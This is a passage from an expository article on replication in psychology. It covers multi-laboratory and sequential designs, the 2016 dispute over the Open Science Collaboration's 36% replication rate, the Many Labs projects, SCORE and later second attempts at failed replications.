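Pawel and colleagues applied this to an experiment on how people interpret the labels others use for groups. A single site would need about 3,000 participants for an 80% chance of a significant result, while two sites would need about half as many in total. The cheapest design had five sites at the lower site cost and two at the higher one. Under a stricter Bayesian criterion, those numbers rose to eight and three. All these results depend on a value of τ that the organiser must specify in advance,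 and on enough suitable laboratories being available.

Hedges and Schauer (2021) instead look for cost-efficient designs for testing whether effects differ between studies, or for estimating how much they vary. They conclude that the Many Labs project may have had enough power to detect some of the larger differences, but that other designs would have been cheaper, more precise or more powerful.

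The best design for this goal also depends on the cost of a site. The table shows the costs of three of the earlier designs that have an 80% chance of detecting a τ of 0.1, calculated with Pawel and colleagues' formula and expressed as the equivalent number of participants.

| Design | A site costs as much as 30 participants | A site costs as much as 300 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 75 laboratories, 100 per group | 17,250 | 37,500 |
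| 11 laboratories, 400 per group | 9,130 | 12,100 |
| 5 laboratories, 1,000 per group | 10,150 | 11,500 |

### Repeating only the unclear results

A project that runs the same number of replications for every finding wastes some of them on findings that the first replication has nearly settled. A sequential design adds data only where the result is unclear. The project on experiments from *Nature* and *Science* used a sequential design with two stages.

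With the same budget of 120 replications, each with 50% power, the organiser can replicate each finding once and stop if the effect is clearly positive or points the wrong way. Otherwise, the organiser runs two more replications and pools all three. If the threshold is 1.96 standard errors at both stages, the false-success rate rises from 2.5% to 4.3%, because a false finding can pass at either stage. Raising the threshold to 2.2 standard errors at both stages brings the rate back to about 2.5%.

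Under this rule, real effects pass 88% of the time, compared with 92% when every finding is replicated three times. But the average finding needs only about two replications, so the budget covers 58 findings instead of 40. The expected rate is 45%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. After correction for known power, the standard error is 7.6 points, which is lower than for any of the three fixed designs. This assumes that pausing between stages takes nothing from the budget and that further teams are ready when needed. A project that has to recruit all its laboratories at the start would save less.

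Micheloud and Held propose a more flexible stopping rule, based on the chance of eventual success given the data so far. Suppose the first replication of the nap study finds a lead of 1 word, and two more of the same size would follow. The pooled result would have a 94% chance of passing the 2.2 threshold if the original estimate of 2.5 words is exactly right, and a 28% chance if the true effect is 1 word. Micheloud and Held again prefer to average over the plausible effects. Given both the original study and the first replication, the average is 63%, so the organiser would probably continue.

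## The dispute over the 2015 psychology project

In March 2016, *Science* published a dispute about how much researchers can learn by replicating each finding once. The Open Science Collaboration had replicated 100 psychology findings once each and reported a replication rate of 36%. The first Many Labs project had repeated 13 findings in 36 samples and reported a rate of 85%. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, argued that the Open Science Collaboration's design made psychology look much worse than it is. They calculated that Many Labs would have reported 34% if it had used the same method. But they changed both the number of replications and the success criterion in their calculation, and the new criterion accounts for more than half of the drop.

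### One hundred findings, one replication each

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) tested findings from articles that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Teams picked articles from a limited pool and chose one key result from each to replicate, usually from the last experiment. They asked the original authors for materials and comments on the plan. By the deadline, they had completed 100 replications.

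Of the 100 original results, 97 were positive. The replications of those 97 had an average planned power of 92%, so about 89 should have been significant if every original effect was real and accurately estimated. Only 35 (36%) were. The replications were only slightly larger than the originals, with a median of 68 degrees of freedom (roughly, participants) compared with 54. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

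The collaboration also found that the original estimate lay inside the replication's 95% confidence interval in 47% of cases. The teams judged that 39% of the findings had replicated. When the collaboration combined each replication with its original, 68% of the effects were significant, though it warned that publication bias could inflate that figure. It described its evidence as "broad-and-shallow", with little precision about any single finding, and contrasted this with the "narrow-and-deep" approach of Many Labs.

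### Thirteen findings, 36 samples

For the first Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues chose 12 short, simple studies. They recruited 6,344 people in 36 samples, 27 in laboratories and nine online. Most samples had between 80 and 200 people, but the two largest had 1,000 and 1,329.

The pooled data clearly confirmed ten of 13 effects. An eleventh effect was significant when pooled but very small. In that study, imagining a conversation with a member of another ethnic group made people slightly more willing to meet one. The remaining two effects failed to replicate. Seeing an American flag did not make people more conservative, and seeing a faint picture of banknotes did not make them more supportive of the existing social system. The success rate is therefore 77% or 85%, depending on whether the very small effect counts.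 Yarkoni (2013), in *What we can and can't learn from the Many Labs Replication Project*, counts ten successes, while Gilbert and colleagues use 85%.

Some sources count 16 effects instead of 13 because one study, on anchoring, asked people to estimate four quantities: the height of Mount Everest, the population of Chicago, the distance from San Francisco to New York and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Counting each question separately adds three effects. Sixteen effects in 36 samples would give 576 results, but Klein and colleagues dropped two because of a recording error at one site, which leaves 574.

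Gilbert and colleagues count anchoring as four effects in their 574 single-laboratory results but as one in their pooled success rate of 85%. Counting it as four in both would make the pooled rate 14 of 16, or 88%.

### The drop from 85% to 34%

Gilbert and colleagues treated each of the 574 results as if it were the only replication of its finding, and checked whether its estimate fell inside the original study's 95% confidence interval. Only 195 (34%) did. They compared this with the 85% from the pooled data and concluded that replicating each finding once "severely underestimates the actual rate of replication".

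However, the 85% is the share of effects that were significant in the pooled data, and it does not depend on the original confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues published enough detail on 16 effects to calculate both rates under each criterion.

| Success criterion | One laboratory at a time | All laboratories pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate inside the original's 95% interval | 34% | 40% (6 of 15) |
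| Significant in the original direction | 65% | 88% (14 of 16) |

The pooled interval test covers only 15 effects because one has no original interval. Several pooled estimates lie very close to the edge of an interval, and up to eight of the 15 would pass with unweighted averages. Pooling therefore adds 6 to 19 percentage points under the interval criterion and about 22 under the significance criterion. The rest of the difference between 34% and 85% comes from switching criteria.

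In an independent check, *Replication Crisis in Psychology* (2016), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, reran Gilbert and colleagues' code and got a similar result. Of the 574 single-laboratory intervals, 388, or about two-thirds, excluded zero.

The interval criterion gives such a low rate partly because some effects were much larger in Many Labs than in the original studies. The next table shows seven of these effects, in standard deviations.

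| Effect | Original estimate and 95% interval | Pooled estimate | Pooled estimate inside the interval? | Samples with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (babies born) | 0.93 (0.51 to 1.33) | 2.42 | No | 100% |
| "Allow" or "forbid" speeches against democracy | 0.65 (0.57 to 0.73) | 1.96 | No | 97% |
| Describing a choice as gains or losses | 1.13 (0.89 to 1.37) | 0.60 | No | 86% |
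| Using a ticket more readily after paying for it | 0.23 (−0.04 to 0.50) | 0.27 | Yes | 50% |
| Granting foreign reporters the access one's own have | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.27) | 0.30 | No | 36% |
| Imagined contact | 0.86 (0.14 to 1.57) | 0.13 | No | 11% |
| American flag | 0.50 (0.01 to 0.99) | 0.03 | Yes | 0% |

The anchoring question about babies produced a significant result in every sample, but it fails the interval test because the effect was more than twice as large as in the original study. The original anchoring estimate is also an average over 15 questions in a differently designed experiment, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. No sample confirmed the flag effect, but it passes the test because the original interval almost reaches zero.

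When critics objected to the choice of criterion, Gilbert and colleagues replied in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment* that the issue was "a red herring", because the interval criterion had led to much the same conclusions as the other measures in the 2015 project. That is fair for the 2015 data, where the rates were 36% and 47%. But in the Many Labs data, which Gilbert and colleagues used to estimate the effect of relying on single replications, the choice of criterion nearly doubles the single-laboratory rate.

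### Why two accurate studies often miss each other's intervals

Gilbert and colleagues also asked how many of the 100 replications should have failed by chance if every original finding was true. They started by claiming that sampling error alone should put 5% of replications outside the original study's 95% confidence interval. This is a common mistake. The 95% is how often such intervals contain the true effect, whereas a replication produces another estimate with its own error.

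In the nap experiment, the original interval extends 1.96 words on either side of the estimate. If the replication has the same number of volunteers, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √2, or 1.41, words. The new estimate has an 83.4% chance of falling inside the original interval, because the two estimates must differ by less than 1.96/1.41, or 1.39, standard errors.

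If the replication has c times as many participants as the original, the chance is

2Φ(1.96 / √(1 + 1/c)) − 1.

This gives 74% for a replication half the size of the original and 89% for one twice the size. The figure approaches 95% only as the replication becomes infinitely large, as members of the 2015 project noted in their reply, *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016).

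The 2015 project applied the test the other way round, checking whether the original estimate fell inside the replication's interval. It did in 47% of cases, a figure Gilbert and colleagues describe as if it were the share of replications inside the original intervals. A larger replication lowers the expected rate on this version of the test, because its interval is narrower but the original estimate is just as noisy. The collaboration calculated from the actual sample sizes that 78.5% of the original estimates should have fallen inside if the true effects were the same.

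Anderson and colleagues compare this 78.5% with the observed 47%. The expected figure applies only to the 73 studies for which the collaboration could calculate the standard error of a correlation. The observed rate in those studies was 41%, so the shortfall is somewhat larger than Anderson and colleagues suggest.

Gilbert and colleagues responded that the correction helps their case, since it means that chance causes more failures than they had assumed. With the correction, chance alone would put about 21% of the original estimates outside the replications' confidence intervals, rather than 5%, but 59% of the 73 estimates fell outside.

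### The 65.5% benchmark

Gilbert and colleagues also argued that many of the 2015 replications had used different populations and procedures from the original studies, which would add random variation on top of sampling error. To measure this variation, they returned to Many Labs, treated each sample's result as an "original", and counted how many of the other samples' results for the same effect agreed with it by the interval criterion. On average, 65.5% did. They concluded that more than 34 of the 100 replications would have failed by chance even if every original finding was true.

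Lakens (2016), who co-authored the 2015 paper but not the reply, called this number meaningless because the Many Labs samples differed so much in size. The interval from the smallest sample (79 people) would contain the estimate from the largest (1,329 people) about 94% of the time, but the interval from the largest would contain the estimate from the smallest only 36% of the time.

This objection is valid but explains little of the gap. Only two of the 36 samples had more than 300 people. If the effects do not vary, applying the formula to every pair of published sample sizes gives an average of about 81%, so unequal sizes lower the 83% benchmark by only about 2 points. Most of the remaining drop, to the 65.5% that Gilbert and colleagues measured, probably reflects real differences between the samples.

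A stronger objection is that those differences came mainly from a few very large effects. Anderson and colleagues point out that in Many Labs, the largest effects varied most between sites and the smallest varied least. A rough calculation from the project's I² values, assuming equal sample sizes, gives an average expected agreement of about 53% for the five largest effects (the four anchoring questions and the one about speeches) and about 78% for the other eleven. Those five effects were all larger than one standard deviation. The average effect in the 2015 replications was a correlation of 0.20 (about 0.4 standard deviations), so the 78% figure is more relevant.

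A benchmark for small effects should use the variation found in small effects, even if larger effects vary more only because large numbers tend to vary more than small ones. Gilbert and colleagues raised that possibility, saying the link between effect size and variation might be "a trivial statistical artifact".

Random variation also doesn't easily explain the direction of the failures. When one Many Labs sample disagreed with another, the "replication" had the larger effect about half the time, as expected if the differences are random. In the 2015 project, only 5% of the replications had intervals entirely above the original estimate, and nearly half had intervals entirely below it. Something had made the original estimates too large or the replication estimates too small.

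### Poor copies or inflated originals

Gilbert and colleagues blamed the replications. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. When the original authors had endorsed the protocol, 60% of replications succeeded, compared with 15% when they had not. The 95% interval for the endorsed studies ran from 47.5% to 70.9%, which includes 65.5% but not 78%. Because it includes 65.5%, Gilbert and colleagues said that the data were consistent with every original finding being true.

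Anderson and colleagues answered that the unendorsed group included 18 cases in which the original authors had not replied and 11 in which they had raised concerns. Authors who doubted their own results may have been less willing to endorse a replication. Of the six replications that Gilbert and colleagues listed as poor copies, three had changes that the original authors had recommended or endorsed, and a fourth had succeeded. Researchers in Many Labs 5 later tested the argument directly by running new replications. The results suggest that poor replication methods were not to blame for the failures to replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications* (2020).

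One example in the fidelity argument does concern the number of replications. A team in Amsterdam showed Dutch students a video of Stanford students discussing their university's admissions policy, and did not find the original effect. The same researchers then ran two more versions at a college in Massachusetts. One version, which removed the references to Stanford, came close to the original finding (p = 0.078 for the main test). Gilbert and colleagues complain that the project counted only the Amsterdam failure. With one official replication per finding, a project has to choose which attempt to count, and readers who see only the official result don't learn that the attempts differed.

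The other explanation for the shrinking effects is that the original estimates were inflated. Gilbert and colleagues said that their opponents had given no evidence of inflation. But 97 of the 100 original results were positive, which would require almost perfect power even if every tested hypothesis was true. Ingre and Nilsonne later calculated that the 36% rate was inconsistent with a literature free of publication bias. They estimated that psychologists observed negative evidence 55 to 98 times for every negative result published.

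### Results that settled neither question

Other researchers objected to how both sides had divided replications into successes and failures. Simonsohn (2016), in *Evaluating Replications*, argued that the replicators had counted inconclusive results as failures, while Gilbert and colleagues had counted them as successes. Each side's interval test also ignored the sampling error in one of the two studies it compared.

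If the original estimate is even slightly inflated, the interval from a large enough replication will exclude it, so the replicators' test would fail most true findings as replications got larger. Gilbert and colleagues' test, in contrast, passes too many false findings. Suppose an original result has a p-value of 0.049 and the true effect is zero. The original interval then stops just short of zero, and about half of all replications will fall inside it by chance. The nap study had stronger original evidence, but if its true effect were zero, a replication of the same size would still have a 29% chance of passing, compared with 2.5% under the significance criterion.

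Simonsohn applied the small telescopes method and a Bayesian method, and about 30% of the replications were inconclusive under each. He suggested that the project should have reported about 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 inconclusive results.

Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, found even less certainty. They calculated Bayes factors for 72 of the original studies and their replications, allowing for publication bias in the originals, and treated a Bayes factor below 10 as weak evidence. In 64% of the pairs, neither study provided strong evidence for or against an effect, and no replication provided strong evidence that an effect was absent. On this analysis, the typical replication counted as a failure was too small to provide strong evidence either way.

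Another 2016 reanalysis, by Patil, Peng and Leek, found that 77% of the replication estimates fell inside the original studies' prediction intervals. This is much higher than 47%, but small original studies have such wide prediction intervals that a replication's estimate could fall inside them even if it found no effect.

### How much one replication per finding can hide

The Many Labs data show that single replications of moderate size can miss real effects. The analysis at Lawyers, Guns & Money left out the two effects that had failed in the pooled data, and 386 of the remaining 502 intervals excluded zero. A project with one replication per finding would therefore have missed about 23% of the effects that the pooled data confirmed.

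These misses were concentrated in the smaller effects. On average, 90% of samples had significant results for the ten confirmed effects of about half a standard deviation or more, compared with 36% for the four smaller ones. Sampling error alone can explain most of this. With 100 people, the formula for power gives about a 32% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. The effect of that size, which concerned foreign reporters, was significant in 36% of samples. For imagined contact, with an effect of 0.13, the formula gives about 10%, and 11% of samples had significant results.

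A single laboratory replicating the reporters study would therefore have been more likely to report a failure than a success, even though the pooled data leave almost no doubt that the effect exists. To this extent, Gilbert and colleagues were right that replicating each study only once underestimates how many effects are real.

The pooled rate in Many Labs does not show what the 2015 project would have found with more replications per study, because the two projects tested different kinds of findings. For Many Labs, Klein and colleagues deliberately included some effects already known to be robust. Anderson and colleagues note that Many Labs 3, another project with many sites and very high power, had a success rate of only 30%. Gilbert and colleagues replied that they had only wanted to measure how much single replications understate reproducibility when most effects are real. They also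 criticised the 2015 project's selection of studies, because teams could choose what to replicate and may have favoured findings they doubted.

The rate formula can give a rough estimate of what the 2015 project would have reported if it had repeated every finding often enough to detect all the real effects. The table shows the calculation, which uses the observed rate of 36% and an assumed false-success rate of 2.5%.

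| Average power of one replication | Share of findings that are real | Expected rate with many repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 45% | 47% |
| 55% | 64% | 65% |
| 42% | 85% | 85% |

The power in the top row is the share of Many Labs results that detected the confirmed effects. It is probably too high for the 2015 project, which had fewer very large effects. The middle row uses Vu's prediction of what the project's replication rate would have been if the only problem was how the replicators set their sample sizes. Under these two assumptions, more repeats would have raised the rate by 11 to 29 points of the 49-point gap between 36% and 85%. More repeats would have closed the whole gap only if the replications' average power was as low as 42%, less than half of what the replicators had planned.

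## What psychology's single and multi-laboratory projects found

Projects since 2015 have mostly used much larger samples than the Open Science Collaboration did. Among these later projects, the multi-laboratory ones did not report clearly higher replication rates than the single-replication ones. The multi-laboratory rates range from about 10% to just over 50%, while two large single-replication projects reported 49% and 62%. This suggests that replicating each finding only once was not the main cause of the Open Science Collaboration's low rate.

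### SCORE

The largest of these projects is part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to find out whether people and machines can predict which published claims will hold up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which appeared in April 2026, reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers date from 2009 to 2018 and cover psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology.

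The organisers drew 1,500 eligible papers at random, but a paper could be replicated only if a team had the right skills and resources. Teams started replicating 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of those finished, because its experiments are comparatively easy to repeat.

The replications were significant in the original direction for 55.1% of claims and 49.3% of papers. The second figure weights papers equally, so if a paper has three claims, each counts as a third of a paper. For the 58 psychology papers, the rate was 49.0%.

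SCORE is in effect a single-replication project, because teams replicated 256 of its 274 claims only once. More than one team replicated each of the other 18, using the same protocol for three claims and different protocols for 15. These 18 claims account for only 40 replications, or just over two each. The organisers combined the results for each of them before giving a verdict. Even if this had reversed all 18 verdicts, the replication rate for claims would have moved by less than seven percentage points.

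Its replications had a median sample of 545, compared with 206 in the original studies, and a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. But the median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications, and a sample of 545 has only about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10. The replication median includes findings with no real effect, so the average power to detect the real effects is uncertain. The rate formula implies that 48% of the findings were real if that power was 99.6%, and 60% if it was 80%. In the second case, enough repeats to detect every real effect would have raised the rate from 49% to about 61%.

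In about 10% of the papers in SCORE, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Sampling error alone would produce such a result at most 2.5% of the time if the true effect was zero or in the original direction, so some of the replications probably measured a different effect from the original. Larger samples cannot fix this problem. Teams sometimes had to adapt a study to a new time or place. If a 2009 study had used President Obama as its example of a leader, a team repeating it today would have to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country.

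If half of the papers reported effects that average zero across all reasonable versions of the study, a τ of about 0.17 standard deviations would explain the reversed results. It would also produce equally many false successes, which would account for about ten of the 49 percentage points. Repeating each claim in several laboratories would expose many of these false successes, but SCORE has too few repeats to show how common they are.

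The choice among 13 success criteria changed the measured replication rate more than repeats plausibly could have. The lowest rate, 28.6%, came from checking whether the original estimate lay inside the replication's confidence interval. The highest, 74.8%, came from combining each replication with its original. The small telescopes method gave 69%, counting inconclusive results as successes. Researchers' own judgments of whether a finding had replicated almost always matched the result of the significance test.

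### The other projects

*Many Labs 2* is the clearest contrast with SCORE. It tested 28 findings in more than 60 laboratories each, with a median total sample of 7,157, which was 64 times the median of the original studies, according to the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated in more than 60 laboratories* (2018). Published accounts give its success rate as either 54% or 50%, depending on the significance threshold. *Many Labs 2* reports that 15 findings were significant in the original direction at the usual threshold of 0.05, and 14 at a much stricter threshold of 0.0001.

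Many Labs 3 repeated ten known effects in 20 university participant pools and one online sample. It mainly tested whether results change over the academic semester, as tired or less motivated students sign up towards the end. Only three of the ten effects replicated.

Registered Replication Reports are multi-laboratory projects that usually test one finding. A journal reviews the protocol in advance, a dozen or more laboratories follow it, and the journal publishes the combined result whatever it is. Six of the seven reports in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* failed to replicate the original finding. One of the six tested ego depletion, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. The seventh replicated the finding that describing a face in words makes people worse at recognising it later.

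Two single-replication projects help show how much sample size matters. The Social Science Replication Project tried to repeat one main finding from every eligible experiment published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015. Its samples averaged about five times the size of the originals, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Boyce, Mathur and Frank's *Eleven years of student replication projects* (2023) covers 176 replications by graduate students on a ten-week methods course at Stanford. The course had a limited budget, and the typical replication had 86% as many participants as its original.

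| Project | Findings | Repeats per finding | Participants per finding | How the findings were chosen | Success criterion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE | 274 claims in 164 papers | 1 for nearly all | Median 545 | Random sample of papers, narrowed by feasibility | Significant, same direction | 49% of papers |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 1, extended after a failure | About 5 times the original | Every eligible experiment from 2010 to 2015 | Significant, same direction | 62% |
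| Student replications | 176 | 1 | Median 59 | Students' interests and budgets | Judgement of two raters | 49% |
| Many Labs 2 | 28 | More than 60 | Median 7,157 | Classic and recent findings with short procedures | Pooled result significant, same direction | 50% or 54% |
| Many Labs 3 | 10 | 21 | Up to about 3,400 | Known effects with short procedures | Pooled result significant, same direction | 30% |
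| Registered Replication Reports | 7 | 12 or more | Usually over 1,000 | Prominent findings, one at a time | Pooled result supports the original | 14% |

The student replications had the smallest samples in the table but the same success rate as SCORE. Sample size may still matter, because the students could choose findings with strong original evidence (the median p-value was 0.0001) and the raters judged the whole pattern of results rather than a single test. Within the student data, success was unrelated to the replication's size relative to the original. The design of the experiment was a better predictor. Replications succeeded 65% of the time when each participant experienced all the conditions, which removes much of the noise from differences between people, and 36% of the time when different people experienced each condition.

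### Why 60 laboratories did not raise the rate

More replications can turn a false failure into a success, but only if the effect exists. With 7,157 participants split into two equal groups, a study has 80% power to detect an effect of just 0.07 standard deviations if the effect does not vary between laboratories. Too few participants therefore cannot explain the 13 findings that failed in Many Labs 2 at the 0.05 threshold, unless the effects were tiny.

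The results from individual laboratories support this reading. The Center for Open Science reports that the findings that failed to replicate did so in almost every sample, with no more successes than chance would produce. Findings that replicated, especially those with large effects, did so in almost every sample. Effect sizes depended more on which finding was tested than on who took part or where, as *Many Labs 2* also concluded. If the failed findings were real in some populations but not in others, successes should have clustered in certain places.

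A single small replication is still not as good as 60. Each Many Labs 2 laboratory contributed fewer than 120 people per finding on average, so one laboratory alone would probably have missed several of the smaller real effects, as in the first Many Labs project.

SCORE avoided much of this problem without repeating its replications, because its typical replication had a sample more than four times as large as that of one Many Labs 2 laboratory. By 2018, single-replication projects were increasing statistical power with larger samples, and multi-laboratory projects with more sites. The gap in power between the two designs was much smaller than when the Open Science Collaboration and the first Many Labs project published their results.

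### The choice of findings

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) lists the results of seven earlier projects, each by its own main criterion. The comparison below groups them by design.

| Design | Project rates | All findings together |
|---|---|---|
| One replication per finding | 37%, 61%, 62%, 78% | 89 of 173 (51%) |
| Many laboratories per finding | 30%, 50%, 77% | 27 of 51 (53%) |

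Replication rates vary by more than 40 percentage points among projects of the same design, but the overall rates for the two designs, 51% and 53%, differ by only two points. The 37% rate is from the Open Science Collaboration's project, and the 78% rate is from a project in experimental philosophy, which tests people's intuitions about philosophical questions. Both projects replicated each finding once. Experimental philosophers evidently study effects that are easier to reproduce, or use methods that make them easier to reproduce. The overall rates also depend on how many findings each project contributed, so their similarity is partly luck. Boyce and colleagues count 29 successes, not 27, in the three Many Labs projects, apparently because they accept weaker significant results.

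Organisers' reasons for choosing findings can raise or lower the replication rate. Klein and colleagues chose to include some robust effects in the first Many Labs project. A special issue of *Social Psychology* instead sought replications of important findings with "uncertain truth value", meaning few confirmations or imprecise estimates. Ten of its 13 studies failed to confirm the original result, according to *Psychology, replication & beyond*.

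Multi-laboratory projects that test a single finding have an even lower rate. *A Review of Multisite Replication Projects in Social Psychology* (Baumeister, Tice and Bushman) covered all 36 such projects in social psychology. Four (11%) clearly supported the original hypothesis, five had mixed results and 27 failed. The rate is probably this low because researchers seldom recruit 20 laboratories to check a finding that nobody doubts, which makes 11% a poor estimate for social psychology in general. Social psychology studies succeeded 36% of the time in the student replications, even though those had far less power.

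Random sampling is the best protection against this problem. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* describes the Open Science Collaboration's project as the only large-scale attempt to assess psychology broadly, since other projects concentrated on selected findings. SCORE is a second, and it started from a better sample. But its rate applies only to findings that a volunteer team had the resources to repeat. Nobody knows whether expensive studies, such as those that follow people for years, replicate more or less often.

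Some psychologists blame failed replications in multi-laboratory projects on the projects' methods rather than on the original findings. They argue that a protocol 20 laboratories can follow may be too simple or too detached from its setting to produce the effect, and that repeating it 20 times will not help. The debate continued in 2025, when Harmon-Jones and colleagues published recommendations for making replications of laboratory experiments more valid. A critical reply, *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods*, objected that original studies should meet the same standard. It also noted that psychology journals report more significant results than the power of typical studies can explain. The disagreement is hard to settle by comparing projects, because a bad protocol and an absent effect both produce failures in every laboratory. Testing the same findings with two protocols separates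 these explanations better.

### Ten disputed findings, tested again

Many Labs 5 did this for ten findings from the Open Science Collaboration's project. The original authors had objected to each replication plan before the data came in, and the replicators had not fully addressed their concerns. Only one of the ten findings had replicated in that project. If poor methods caused many of the project's failures, as Gilbert and colleagues argued, these were among the most likely cases.

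Ebersole and colleagues rebuilt the 2015 protocol for each finding and also wrote a revised one, which experts reviewed and a journal accepted before data collection began. Some revisions called for participants more like those in the original study, and others replaced materials that had not worked. Three to nine laboratories tested each finding, with 13,955 participants at 59 sites in total. For half of the findings, the laboratories randomly assigned people to one protocol or the other, so differences between the two groups of participants could not explain a difference in results.

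In Many Labs 5, none of the ten findings replicated with the 2015 protocols, and two did with the revised ones. If the original effects had been as large as published, about nine of the ten should have been significant with either protocol. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies and 0.11 in the 2015 replications. In Many Labs 5, it was 0.04 with the 2015 protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones. On average, revising a protocol changed the correlation by only 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the analysis.

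The table gives the correlations for six of the findings, because the averages don't show some informative cases. The last column is based on all the Many Labs 5 data for each finding, pooled without the original study or the 2015 replication.

| Finding | Original study | 2015 replication | 2015 protocol, new data | Revised protocol | All new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where people look during a potentially offensive remark | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 (p = 0.004) |
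| What victims and perpetrators need in order to reconcile | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 (p = 0.009) |
| Effects of words about action and inaction | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.07 (p = 0.02) |
| Showing anger in a negotiation | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.10 (p = 0.07) |
| Disbelief in free will and cheating | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 (p = 0.37) |
| Match between implicit and stated racial attitudes | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.16 | −0.06 (p = 0.40) |

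A team in Amsterdam had tested the finding in the top row with a video about Stanford's admissions policy. Gilbert and colleagues said that Dutch students could not be expected to react as Americans had. In Many Labs 5, participants in the revised version first watched a video explaining affirmative action, but the effect was almost the same as without it. The Amsterdam replication had only 30 participants, and Ebersole and colleagues estimated its power to detect an effect of the size they found at 46% or less. So the Amsterdam team's 2015 replication probably missed a real effect, and the small sample explains this better than the unfamiliar video does.

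Using several laboratories did not prevent the same mistake. Each protocol ran in three laboratories with about 140 people in total, and neither result was significant alone. Only the combined data from both protocols, with 276 people, gave a clear answer. A project that had run only one protocol would have recorded a second failure for an effect that appears to be real.

The second row fits Gilbert and colleagues' argument better. In that study, the replicators had replaced military service with a honeymoon. The revised protocol used a story that participants could relate to more easily, about a student whose roommate wants them to move out. It produced a significant effect, unlike the honeymoon version. The difference between the protocols was also significant (p = 0.01), although one such difference in ten comparisons could be chance. The effect under the revised protocol was still only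 a third as large as the original.

Of the ten findings, only the one in the bottom row had replicated in 2015, and just barely. In Many Labs 5, it failed to replicate with either protocol, and the pooled estimate was in the opposite direction. The 2015 success may have been a false positive. The finding's effects also varied the most between laboratories, so it may depend on conditions that nobody has identified.

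Of the nine findings that failed to replicate in 2015, three were significant in the pooled new data. Two of these effects were so small that the original studies would have had little chance of detecting them. Whether their 2015 failures count as false depends on whether the original claim was that an effect exists or that it is as large as published.

### Other second attempts

In 2024, Boyce and colleagues reported 17 attempts to repeat experiments that had already failed to replicate once. Five of the 17 (29%) mostly or fully reproduced the original result, though with smaller effects. The researchers suspected these five succeeded because they had larger samples or better methods, such as checks that participants were paying attention.

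If second attempts have a 2.5% false-success rate and 80% power, a 29% success rate implies that about 35% of the original failures were false. At 60% power, the estimate rises to 47%. With only 17 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 13% to 53%, so these estimates are rough.

The Social Science Replication Project planned to collect more data for findings that failed to replicate at the first stage. Twelve of its 21 findings were significant at that stage. The organisers collected more data for the other nine, and two of them became significant. They also mistakenly collected more data for one of the first 12, which then lost its significance, so the final count was 13. That result points to a bias in the two-stage design, because retesting only failures can correct false failures but not false successes.

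The findings that still failed to replicate had an average effect close to zero, while those that replicated had effects averaging 75% of the original size. Low power therefore probably does not explain most of the remaining failures.

| Second attempt | Earlier failures tested again | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* and *Science*, second stage | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Many Labs 5, 2015 protocols | 9 | 0 |
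| Many Labs 5, revised protocols | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Many Labs 5, both protocols pooled | 9 | 3 (33%) |
| Second attempts reported in 2024 | 17 | 5 (29%) |

These results are roughly what we would expect from replications of modest power. If half of the findings a project tests are real and each replication has 50% power, 34% of the failed replications are of real findings. That share falls to 17% with 80% power and to 5% with 95% power.

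The Open Science Collaboration's project had a replication rate of 36%. If between 22% and 33% of its failures were false, correcting them would raise that rate to between 50% and 57%, which falls within the range of 47% to 65% estimated from the replications' power. This suggests that using single replications explains a substantial part of the project's low rate, but not most of its failures.

The retested findings were not a random sample of failures, however. Researchers are more likely to try again when they can see something wrong with the first attempt, which would make false failures look too common. Many Labs 5 chose findings whose original authors had raised objections. False failures should have been unusually common among these findings if the objections were sound, but unusually rare if authors tend to object when they doubt that their result will survive. The Center for Open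 Science's *Replications of replications* (2020) reports that Hans IJzerman, one of the project's authors, also warned that findings that had already failed once might be unlikely to do better, whatever the experts advised.

The 2024 paper recommends giving up on an effect after one failed replication unless that replication had an obvious weakness in its sample or procedure. This is sensible advice for a student looking for a finding to build on, since about seven in ten second attempts also failed. It is less suitable for a project meant to measure the reproducibility rate accurately, because real effects that failed to replicate the first time would still be counted as failures.

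### A retracted 86%

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) reported a much higher replication rate than the other projects. Four laboratories each contributed four new findings. The laboratory that discovered an effect first confirmed it in a new study with about 1,500 people. All four laboratories then tried to replicate it, with about 1,500 people each. Of these replications, 86% were significant in the expected direction. When one laboratory repeated another's finding, the effect was on average 97% as large as in the confirmatory study.

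Every finding had four replications, but the 86% counts each of the 64 attempts separately, so it is a success rate for single replications and pooling did not raise it. Large samples are a better explanation for the high rate. They gave each replication high power and made the confirmatory estimates precise, so those estimates had little inflation.

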